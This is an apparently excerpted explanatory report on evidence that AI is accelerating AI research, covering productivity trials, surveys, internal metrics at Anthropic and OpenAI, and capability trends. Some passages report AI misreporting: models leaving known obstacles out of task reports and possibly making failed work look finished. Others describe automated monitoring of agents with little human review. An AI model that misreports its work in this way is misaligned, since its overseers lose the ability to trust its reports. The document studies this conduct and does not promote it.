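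Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Working from a description of the trial, economists forecast a saving of 39% and machine-learning experts forecast 38%.

Because the developers defined each task before the coin flip, splitting work into more pieces or producing longer code with AI could not improve the result. The estimate is rough because so few people took part, and the true slowdown could plausibly have been anywhere from 2% to 39%. Screen recordings show that with AI, the developers spent less time writing code and looking things up, and more time writing prompts, waiting and checking the output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions.

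The setting was also hard for AI because the projects averaged more than a million lines of code and the developers already knew them well. Becker and colleagues say their result is consistent with large speed-ups on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. AI laboratories do both kinds of work, maintaining large established systems and writing many short programs for single experiments.

The tools have improved greatly since then, so the 19% figure is weak evidence about AI in 2026. The gap between what the developers believed and what was measured is still relevant, because much of the later evidence comes from people's own estimates. The developers predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest, but they were wrong about whether AI helped.

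### The follow-up

METR (2026) started a second trial with newer tools in August 2025. The 57 developers, ten of whom had been in the first trial, submitted more than 800 tasks. With AI, the returning developers needed an estimated 18% less time (plausible range 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones needed 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both ranges include zero, so AI may have made no difference to either group's speed.

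METR thinks the real speed-up was probably larger, because the trial lost the people and tasks for which AI helped most. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One said he avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20.

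Suppose a developer has five tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and one task that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. All six take 30 hours without AI and 12 with it, a saving of 60%. If the developer withholds the long task, the trial measures no saving. The example is extreme, but it shows why the bias makes AI look less useful than it is.

The trial had other problems too. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged more people from taking part. Some developers never finished the tasks they had to do without AI. Others ran agents in the background while working on something else, which made it hard for them to say how long a task had taken. METR concludes that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much more.

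### A company that set out to double its output

Companies can avoid this selection problem by recording everything their developers do. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told his engineers to double their productivity within a year by using AI. He measured productivity in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before they are added to the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

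The average active developer went from about 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. To estimate how much of this came from AI, He et al. compared each developer's output before and after they started using it, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. On their preferred estimate, AI raised output 1.46-fold. About 12% came as soon as a developer started using AI, and most of the rest built up as they used it more.

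The estimated effect depends heavily on the method. Two alternative methods give average gains after adoption of only 14% and 18%, neither of which is statistically significant. He and colleagues argue that these methods underestimate a gain that grows over time. Output rose by 44% in projects started since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the 12% estimate is uncertain. This fits METR's first trial, in which AI did badly on large, old projects.

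There is little sign that engineers split their work into smaller pieces to reach their managers' target for pull requests. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the number of new features and bug fixes rose faster than the total number of pull requests. But nobody measured what the additional code was worth to the company.

Reviewers could not keep up because the number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, which doubled the number each had to handle. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. AI reviewers took over much of the work. Developers did not later have to undo a larger share of changes, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though it would not reveal code that was merely harder to maintain.

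This company had unlimited AI budgets, many new projects and strong pressure from senior management, so He and colleagues treat their result as an upper bound on what a typical company would see. Frontier laboratories have similar advantages and better models, so the result may not be an upper bound for them.

### From code to finished software

Developers can open more pull requests without finishing more products. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a platform where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier, and compared how their output changed. It used the earlier year because many developers who seemed not to use AI in the year of adoption might have been using it privately.

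Developers who used every kind of AI tool, up to agents that work unsupervised, wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. They made 2.8 times as many commits (saved sets of changes) and 2.5 times as many pull requests. But they worked on only 1.5 times as many projects and published only 1.3 times as many releases (finished versions of their software).

A simple example shows how a large gain can shrink this way. Suppose a team needs 100 hours for each release and AI makes writing code 2.8 times as fast. In the last column, the AI's code also takes 10% longer to review and test.

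| Hours per release | Without AI | Faster writing | Faster writing, more review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 40 | 14.3 | 14.3 |
| Review and testing | 30 | 30 | 33 |
| Planning and publishing | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Total | 100 | 74.3 | 77.3 |
| Releases from the same hours | 1 | 1.35 | 1.29 |

The team writes code 180% faster but finishes only 29% to 35% more software. By Amdahl's law, even if the team wrote code instantly, its output would rise by no more than two thirds unless AI also sped up the other work.

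The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. Demirer and colleagues estimate that it is 0.25 between AI's output at one stage and human effort at the next. At that value, if the cost of code fell by half relative to the cost of review, developers would use only about 19% more code per hour of review. The two are therefore strong complements, so more code does little to make up for a shortage of reviewers.

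The count of releases could understate the gain. Unlike the team in the example, which writes only as much code as it can publish, the real developers made about twice as many commits per release as before. Some of their work may have gone into larger releases or unfinished projects. If so, we might expect people to use the new software more. Demirer and colleagues checked four large app marketplaces, where new apps had generally become more common since mid-2025, and found no increase in the total use of new apps in their first three months. Either the additional apps were poor or users had not yet found them.

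The study also leaves out most software that companies write for their own use, including nearly all the software an AI laboratory uses to train its models. A laboratory can benefit from a new training program without finding customers for it. But it still has to test the program, often on scarce chips, so it faces a version of the review bottleneck too.

### What people say about their own speed

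Outsiders cannot easily run trials inside AI companies, so most of the evidence on the people who build frontier models comes from surveys. The results depend heavily on what the surveys ask. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 engineers, researchers and other technical workers how AI had affected the speed and value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how the question was worded.

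METR explains the difference with an academic who uses AI to build a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. If the website takes up a tenth of the working week and AI has no effect on the rest, the speed-up for the week is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9

An academic who builds a website with AI can truthfully report working almost four times as fast, even if the website is barely useful and nobody would have built it without AI. METR had the same problem when it used records of AI sessions to estimate the time saved by seven of its own staff in January 2026. It estimated that the tasks they did with AI would have taken about 1.5 to 13 times as long without it, but treats these figures as a soft upper bound on the true gain (METR, 2026). Epoch AI makes the same point about its own estimates, because engineers without AI would "build less, or build differently".

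Even the answers about value may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those who did may have had unusual views on AI. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong the developers in the first trial had been. Seven people reported gains of at least tenfold on two questions. Two of them had published work that METR could examine, and METR concluded that both had exaggerated.

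In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams about Claude Mythos Preview. The median respondent estimated producing around four times as much as they would have without any AI. The question covered only projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude cases like the website. METR suspects that respondents to Anthropic's surveys still count tasks they took on only because AI made them easy. Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat lower, citing METR's findings on overestimation, but thought it plausible that many of its technical staff were doing their core work several times faster.

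"Four times" can also mean several things, as *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, points out. It could mean that AI is as useful as having every employee think, write and attend meetings four times as fast. It could mean that AI is as useful as having four times as many employees, which would help much less because they would have to coordinate. Or it could mean only that last week's work would have taken four weeks without AI. Redwood Research estimates, with low confidence, that the speed-up in the first sense is about 1.55 times.

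Anthropic had also run a smaller survey to help establish that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research, asking 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026, criticised this survey for several reasons.

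- The sample was small.
- The lowest answer available was a chance of less than 50%, so someone who thought the chance was 49% and someone who thought it was practically zero had to give the same answer.
- One table heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see", which may have encouraged people to play down the model.
- Anthropic contacted the five employees whose answers implied greater capability and asked them to clarify, but did not do the same with the others. One of the five never gave a direct answer, and Anthropic originally counted this as a no.

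METR agreed that Opus 4.6 could not automate research, but mainly because of other evidence. The flaws in this survey would have made AI look weaker, whereas overestimates of time saved make it look stronger. So not every survey by an AI company exaggerates what its models can do. The later poll had eight times as many respondents, but a larger sample does not correct the error if most people misjudge their productivity in the same direction.

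### From faster staff to faster AI

Even if the fourfold figure is right, AI progress would not be four times as fast, because researchers also need chips to test their ideas. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes tests of the model, Anthropic estimated that an uplift of this size would make overall progress less than twice as fast, and that doubling the pace would take an uplift roughly ten times larger.

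Redwood Research gets a different answer from a simple model:

speed of AI research = (speed of staff)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45

If staff work four times as fast with the same chips, research goes about 2.15 times as fast. Redwood Research attributes two thirds of AI progress to research and the rest to larger training runs, which AI assistance does not speed up in this model. Overall progress is then about 1.75 times as fast, and a staff speed-up of 5.3 times would be enough to double it. The result is sensitive to the exponent on staff speed. Redwood Research finds exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, and with staff working four times as fast, that range would make overall progress 1.3 to 2.1 times as fast. Anthropic did not publish the calculation behind its own estimate, so it is hard to say whose estimate is more accurate.

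If Redwood Research's guess of 1.55 is right, overall progress would be only about 18% faster. A figure that low would also weaken the case for compounding. Cunningham and colleagues used the fourfold figure in their calibration and found that each gain in efficiency led to a further gain about 56% as large. With 1.55 instead, the further gain would be only about 18% as large, close to Naam's pessimistic estimate.

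A single uplift figure cannot show whether self-improvement is compounding, because it compares work with and without AI at only one moment. A series of figures is more useful, and the available ones are rising. METR's respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times in March 2027. The GitHub developers' gain in commits was 40% with tools that complete a line of code, 140% with agents that work alongside a person, and 180% with agents that also work unsupervised.

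Most of the people in METR's survey and on GitHub do not build frontier models, so their productivity gains do not feed back into better AI. Gains among Anthropic's staff can improve AI, but rising uplift alone does not show that they do. Researchers would also need evidence that faster staff produced better models sooner than they otherwise would have, and by enough to speed up the next round of development.

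Uplift figures are even less informative about autonomy. They measure what a person produces with AI, so, as METR notes, they leave out any research that AI does on its own. They could also become very large while people still chose every goal and judged every result. For example, Anthropic staff reported a fourfold gain from Claude Mythos Preview, but in a separate survey only one of 18 people thought the model could already replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer. Four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three more months of work on its scaffold.

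In the first weeks of internal use, some employees said the model had made major research contributions independently. Anthropic checked these claims and found that the contributions were real but smaller than people had thought, or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out a plan a person had given it.

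## What Anthropic and OpenAI record about AI in their own research

Anthropic's staff survey measured what employees believe about their own speed. Since June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have also published figures from internal records, such as who wrote each line of code and how often agents finish the tasks researchers give them. Because both companies build frontier models, these records bear more directly on self-improvement than studies of outside programmers do. But each company chose what to measure and release, and AI did much of the scoring.

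### Claude's share of the code

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. The true share may be higher, because Anthropic's tracking misses some of Claude's code, and ordinary programs generate some of the rest.

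The typical engineer also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The daily amount had stayed level from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude could run code as well as suggest it, and climbed faster in 2026, when Claude could work alone for longer. The timing suggests that Claude caused most of the increase.

Claude seems to have added more code than it replaced, so an 80% share of the code does not mean that Claude does 80% of the work people did in 2024. For example, if an engineer merged 100 lines a day in 2024 and 800 in 2026, and Claude wrote 80% of the 800, the other 160 lines would still exceed the engineer's entire daily output in 2024. Some of those 160 lines may be Claude's too, so engineers may well write less by hand than before.

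Anthropic says the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. The overstatement could be large, since the GitHub developers who wrote 17 times as many lines published only 1.3 times as many releases. However, Anthropic does not reward staff for writing more lines, so they have little reason to pad their code. Many of them think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, though not all agree.

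Some of the extra code did work that people would never have got round to. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of 1,000. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Nobody would have spent that long on it, so the time saved is a poor measure of the work's value, as with METR's example of the academic's website.

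An automated Claude reviewer now also reads every proposed code change before Anthropic merges it. When the company tested this reviewer on old code, it caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of the claude.ai website. The engineers who wrote the code had missed all of these bugs, so the reviewer is useful, but it misses too many serious bugs to replace the other checks.

### Success on open-ended tasks

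Anthropic also estimates how often Claude Code completes the tasks that employees give it. A separate Claude model reads the record of each session and counts the session as a success if Claude Code clearly did the job without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer does not know what the answer looks like, the success rate rose from 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026.

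In one such task, a routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and little else. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the debugging option that was causing the crashes and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic says it would normally take two to three days. The goal was vague at the start, but the result was easy to check because the jobs either crashed or kept running, which makes the task quite different from the open research questions that Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents.

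Using Claude to judge Claude could inflate the figures. Epoch AI found that models rate their own work above better work by people, and a judge that reads only the session misses bugs that surface later. A consistently lenient judge would have raised both the 26% and the 76%, so leniency alone would not explain the rise. A more serious possibility is that newer models are better at making failed work look finished. But Anthropic's staff also corrected Claude or took over from it less often as the year went on, which suggests that much of the improvement is real.

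### Who chooses the better next step

Anthropic tested how well Claude models decide what to do next, which is different from finishing a task. It picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour, from sessions between January and March 2026 in which researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems. It gave various Claude models only the work up to that point and asked them to propose a next step. Another Claude, which was shown how the session turned out, judged whether the proposal was better than what the researcher had done.

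Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, beat the researcher 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, did so 64% of the time. Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher went wrong, so it also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well. In those cases, the models' suggestions won about 20% of the time.

Whether Claude would choose better overall depends on how often researchers go wrong. If *p* is the share of moments that are detours, a model with these two success rates would win

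0.64*p* + 0.20(1 − *p*)

of all comparisons. This exceeds one half only if *p* is above 68%. If researchers took a detour at one moment in five, the model would win only 29% of the time. A researcher could still benefit by asking Claude for advice just when a session was going wrong, but recognising those moments is part of the judgement that the test is trying to measure.

The judge knew where the researcher's choice had led but not where the model's would have led. Hindsight therefore counted against the researcher in the first set of moments and for the researcher in the second. To avoid this, Anthropic would have to carry out both suggestions and compare the results. The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence than either figure alone, because both models faced the same moments and the same kind of judge. It suggests that Claude's research judgement is improving but does not show that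 Claude has caught up with Anthropic's researchers.

### What it means for Claude to lead

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September 2026, Anthropic gave a broader estimate that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic counts work as led by Claude when a person sets the task in general terms and supervises, and Claude does most of the work from start to finish, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

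The definition comes from a scale by Epoch AI, which divides AI research and development into more than sixty tasks in six categories and rates how automated each task is from 0 to 5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the upper levels that Anthropic uses.

| Level | What AI does | Share of Anthropic's work, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 3, collaborates | Large parts of a task under close human direction | About two thirds |
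| 4, leads | Most of a task from a high-level prompt, with a person supervising | 26% |
| 5, fully autonomous | Finds the problem, decides what to do, then develops, tests and deploys a solution | None |

Anthropic based the index on Slack messages and other internal records, which probably capture coding and experiments better than they capture lunch conversations about which model to build next. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* also reports the company's warnings that the field has no standard method for such measurements and that relying on AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky.

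The position of the boundary could explain part of the sudden rise. If Claude went from doing slightly less than "most" of many tasks to slightly more, its share at level 4 would jump after a modest improvement in ability. New work can also raise the share. If people kept leading 100 tasks a month and Claude took on 35 that nobody would otherwise have attempted, Claude would lead 26% of the tasks without having taken any over from people.

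The trend is still important despite both effects. In six months, Claude went from leading almost none of the measured work to leading about a quarter of it, and the extra work may improve the next model. But the index measures how people and AI divide the work, not how much faster the work goes.

### OpenAI's research intern

In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI aimed to have an automated research intern by September 2026. In *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, published on 6 September 2026, it said it had met this goal. It defined the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't include a success rate, so a system that finished such tasks only some of the time, with help, could qualify.

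OpenAI used an AI classifier to estimate how often agents succeeded at tasks of different lengths. The estimated success rate generally rose between January and July, but people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The estimates also left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain. For example, if 35 of 100 sessions clearly succeeded, 40 clearly failed and 25 were uncertain, the reported success rate would be 47%, although the true rate could be from 35% to 60%.

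Agents had nevertheless become part of almost everything OpenAI's researchers did. By mid-August, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. The number of experiments per researcher was also the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, though the company had far more computing power by then, so agents may not account for all of the increase. Fewer people asked for technical help in one of the main internal support channels, and one team stopped holding sessions to help colleagues fix their experiments.

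OpenAI sorted the text its agents produced by Epoch AI's categories and found that high-level planning made up only a minimal share. This is weaker evidence of human control than it seems, because a decision about what to train may fill one page while the code to carry it out fills thousands. More informative is OpenAI's direct statement that people still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

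The company's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to Fortune, such a system would be able to set its own research questions. That would make it much closer to autonomous self-improvement than the intern is.

### Which tasks the agents can do

OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026), published on 18 November, estimated that the success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours had doubled from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it had risen from 13% to 35%. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) describes this work as done without human help. The September figures counted successes in which people had intervened, so the rates in the two reports may not be comparable.

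The figures behind the averages vary widely by kind of work. The table combines figures from Infobae and iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian account of the same report.

| Task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
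| Writing inference code, which runs finished models | 25% |

An agent that watches a training run has to notice when something looks wrong and report it. Inference code has to work with a large existing system and run efficiently on expensive chips. The productivity trials fit this pattern too, since AI helped least with large, established codebases.

OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved. Such a change could greatly affect the average success rate even if the agents got no better at any task. For example, if agents succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of inference coding tasks, their overall success rate is 30% when monitoring makes up a tenth of their work and inference coding the rest, but 52% when the work is split evenly. OpenAI's September data suggest that something like this happened, because monitoring and technical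 help were among the uses that grew most between January and August.

Delegation can also hide progress, because researchers who trust an agent more may give it harder problems, which lowers its success rate. Sorting tasks by length only partly corrects for this, since an easy task and a hard one can both take three hours. OpenAI could measure progress more cleanly by giving every new model the same set of past research tasks, but it would have to keep the answers out of the models' training data.

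### What researchers would give up for their agents

The median OpenAI researcher used about $2,400 worth of agent time a day in October, up from $1,500 in September, according to iXBT. The top 10% by usage used around $23,000 or more. These figures are based on the prices OpenAI charges customers, and its own costs may be much lower. High use shows that researchers find agents worth running, and OpenAI also asked a question to roughly estimate their value.

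It asked 101 members of its research organisation what they would give up for three months to keep their advanced coding agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's staff or 30% of its computing power. A team of 100 that would shrink to 60 to keep its agents must expect those 60 to produce about as much as 100 would without agents, which would make each person about 1.7 times as productive. Redwood Research's formula for research speed converts the computing-power answer into a staff speed-up of about 1.3 times.

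Both results are far below the fourfold gain Anthropic's staff reported, and they lie on either side of Redwood Research's guess of 1.55 for Anthropic. They are rough estimates, because the question was hypothetical and people may dislike the thought of losing 40% of their colleagues. The question also covered only advanced coding agents, whereas Anthropic asked its staff to imagine having no AI at all. Still, asking people what they would give up makes it harder to count quick but barely useful tasks as gains.

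Infobae reports that in a smaller poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred OpenAI's latest internal model to a mid-career engineer plus a model from 2024. This is strong evidence that agents have become better assistants than they were two years earlier, but it does not show that they can work without the researcher they assist.

### Who had the ideas

OpenAI also asked its researchers where the central ideas behind two recent models had come from. One of the models was GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Researchers who worked on its pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, credited people with every central idea they named. AI models had helped to carry out the ideas.

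The answers changed slightly for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November. Some pre-training researchers said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was his own but had worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers who worked on later training and on safety monitoring attributed all the ideas they named to people, for both models.

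These accounts are better evidence about autonomy than counts of code, because they concern the ideas that went into a frontier model. But they rely on memory, and people often struggle to say who contributed what to a conversation. Researchers may also prefer to think the important ideas were theirs. Someone who accepts a suggestion from an agent, tests it and builds on it for a month could easily come to regard it as their own.

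The change between the two models is small, but it is in the direction that recursive self-improvement would require. An earlier model contributed to the design of a later one, and did more than implement the researchers' plans. People chose the problem and recognised that the model's suggestion was worth pursuing. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes OpenAI's conclusion that "humans are still central to AI development".

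Several researchers said agents still lacked research taste and produced "AI slop", poor work that needed close checking before anyone tried it at scale. One pre-training researcher thought he was still better than the agents at recognising promising ideas, but had no confidence that this would last.

### The self-improvement rating

GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released to the public with a "High" rating for AI self-improvement, according to the company's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). GPT-6.2 Sol, released alongside it, did not reach that level. The usual definition of the rating concerns assistance, so a "High" rating does not mean that the model was found to improve itself.

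OpenAI defines such ratings in its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for models with dangerous capabilities. In the April 2025 version, a model rates High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what the researchers had in 2024. Fully automated AI research belongs to the next level, Critical. The poll of 28 researchers asked for almost the same comparison, which suggests OpenAI was still using this definition in November. Buntz (2025), in *OpenAI framework*, reported OpenAI's concern in the framework that more advanced systems could cause a "major acceleration" of AI research and development through recursive self-improvement.

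Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, lists the five tests behind the rating:

- finding out why a real OpenAI experiment failed, from its code and logs
- writing a faster kernel for an OpenAI chip
- reducing the time needed to train a small language model to a set accuracy
- improving a trained model at a given task within a fixed budget
- training a model on data from a machine-learning competition

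Every test has a correct answer or a score, and none requires the model to decide what is worth researching. They measure the same sort of ability as the optimisation loops described earlier. Mowshowitz thinks the tests are too few to give a good picture alone, but adequate when OpenAI combines them with its experience of using the model.

That experience depends partly on what the model reports about its work. The system card says that GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles from their task reports. If agents become more capable but their reports become less candid, staff will have to check more of the agents' work, and automatic estimates of the agents' success will become less reliable.

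Anthropic also has an early-warning threshold for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

### What the companies stand to gain

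Both companies had a lot of money at stake when they released these figures, because investors might pay more for a company whose AI speeds up its own research. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that in November, OpenAI was raising funds at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and Anthropic was days away from selling shares to the public.

Other interests work in the opposite direction. In September, several AI leaders called for the industry to slow down after a series of safety incidents. Ghaffary notes in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging regulation only days before the 26% figure came out. A company in that position may want to show that automation is advancing quickly enough to justify rules, while reassuring the public that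 people remain in control. Both companies' figures fit this message, which is a reason to treat them with caution but not evidence that they are false.

Anthropic published the test in which Claude's suggestions lost about 80% of the time, and OpenAI reported that its agents failed at three quarters of inference coding. These results deserve more trust than the headline figures because they are awkward for the companies, which could have left them out if they wanted only to impress investors.

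Outsiders can check very little of this. In January 2026, *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, concluded that public evidence on automated AI research depended almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. Since then the releases have become more detailed, and METR has examined Anthropic's private data. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help its competitors.

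### More of the work, but not a closed loop

The share of work led by AI could keep rising without AI becoming autonomous. Claude could lead every task at Anthropic while a person still set each goal and accepted each result. All the work would then be at level 4 on Epoch AI's scale, and none at level 5. To improve itself autonomously, AI would also have to decide which model to build, notice when the company's tests no longer measured what mattered, and judge whether the successor was good enough to replace it.

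Human supervision can become very limited before that happens. Mint reports that in August about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checked their actions beforehand and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. A second automatic system flagged roughly 100,000 session records a week for further review, and people saw about 50 of the most serious. Staff also supervise the tasks they assign. But with a billion decisions a month, people mostly judge the agents' output and rely on other AI systems to monitor how the agents produce it.

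## Whether AI progress has sped up, and whether AI is the cause

If AI is helping to build better AI, models should be improving faster than before. On several measures, they have improved faster since 2024. But new training methods, larger models and changes in the tests can also make progress look faster, so the speedup is evidence of self-improvement only if AI caused it.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

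AI models soon answer nearly every question on a benchmark correctly. Researchers then need a harder benchmark, and they cannot directly compare its scores with the old ones. METR avoided this problem in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) by rating each task by how long it takes a human expert. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR combined three sets of tasks. The easiest were 66 short steps of software work that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, and the hardest included research problems that can occupy an expert for eight hours.

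METR then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t / h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and k reflects how sharply the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model has a 50% chance of success, so h is its time horizon.

Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Its horizon at an 80% success rate was only 27 minutes, about the same as for older models. These two figures give a k of about 0.58, so the curve predicts that the model would complete about 71% of one-hour tasks and 30% of 20-hour tasks. A five-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model can reliably do five hours of human work, or that it works for five hours.

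METR found in a 2025 paper that horizons had doubled about every seven months over six years. Recent doublings have been faster. The table uses horizons from the newsletter Understanding AI.

| Model | Release | Time horizon | Average doubling time since the model above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6.3 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 3.7 months |
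| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3.0 months |

Estimates that use more models put the doubling time since 2024 at roughly four months. Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, puts it at about 3.5 months. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the test's 2026 update, finds that horizons now grow about tenfold a year, doubling every 3.6 months. Before 2024, they grew about threefold a year.

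The newest figures are also the least certain, because the test has few tasks long enough to challenge the best models. Discussing the Opus 4.6 result, Joel Becker of METR said staff were "increasingly nervous about the measurements" (Coast FM, *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure*). The problem has since grown. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

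### How a capability index works

A capability index combines many benchmarks without needing to know how long a person would take. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) explains the method for an index it built from mathematics benchmarks. Each model has an ability θ. Each question has a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which reflects how well the question separates strong models from weak ones. The predicted chance of a correct answer is

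p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

If a model's ability equals the question's difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If its ability is one unit higher, the chance is 73% when the question's discrimination is 1 and 95% when it is 3. A program adjusts all the abilities, difficulties and discriminations together until the predictions match the models' real answers as closely as possible. Two models that never took the same test can be compared if other models took both tests.

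The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. On its main index, which covers more than mathematics, each doubling of software efficiency adds about the same number of points. A straight line on that index therefore represents exponential progress, and acceleration means the line gets steeper.

### The first acceleration

In April 2026, Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures: its main index, METR's time horizons, the mathematics index and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. It fitted eight kinds of curve to each, ranging from a straight line, the slowest, to a hyperbola, the fastest, which reaches infinity at a finite date, as the growth model does when r is above 1. To test how well the curves could forecast, Epoch AI fitted each one to the early data, checked its predictions for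 the following six months, then added another AI model to the data and repeated the test.

Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. The best fit for all three was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for all other models. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

Two straight lines suggest that progress moved to a faster but steady rate. A strengthening self-improvement loop should have produced a curve that kept getting steeper. The test could not rule out a steepening curve, because several fit individual measures nearly as well.

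The timing makes AI an unlikely cause of this first acceleration. Reasoning models appeared in late 2024, and in METR's trial in early 2025, AI slowed experienced programmers down. A better explanation is that developers had learned to train models by rewarding them for solving problems whose answers a program can check. Models also began to use more computing power for each answer around the same time, so Epoch AI cannot separate the effects of the two changes.

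Some of this faster progress may be temporary. The analysis of METR's 2026 update predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing power. A laboratory that uses 1% of its training computation for reinforcement learning can increase that amount thirtyfold by raising the share to 30%, without buying more chips. After that, using all its training computation for reinforcement learning would increase the amount only a little more than threefold.

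WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions unlike those developers have been training models for. It also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change would have been hard to detect. But the three measures that did show acceleration mostly test programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. Progress on other kinds of work may not have accelerated as much.

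### METR's assessment of Anthropic

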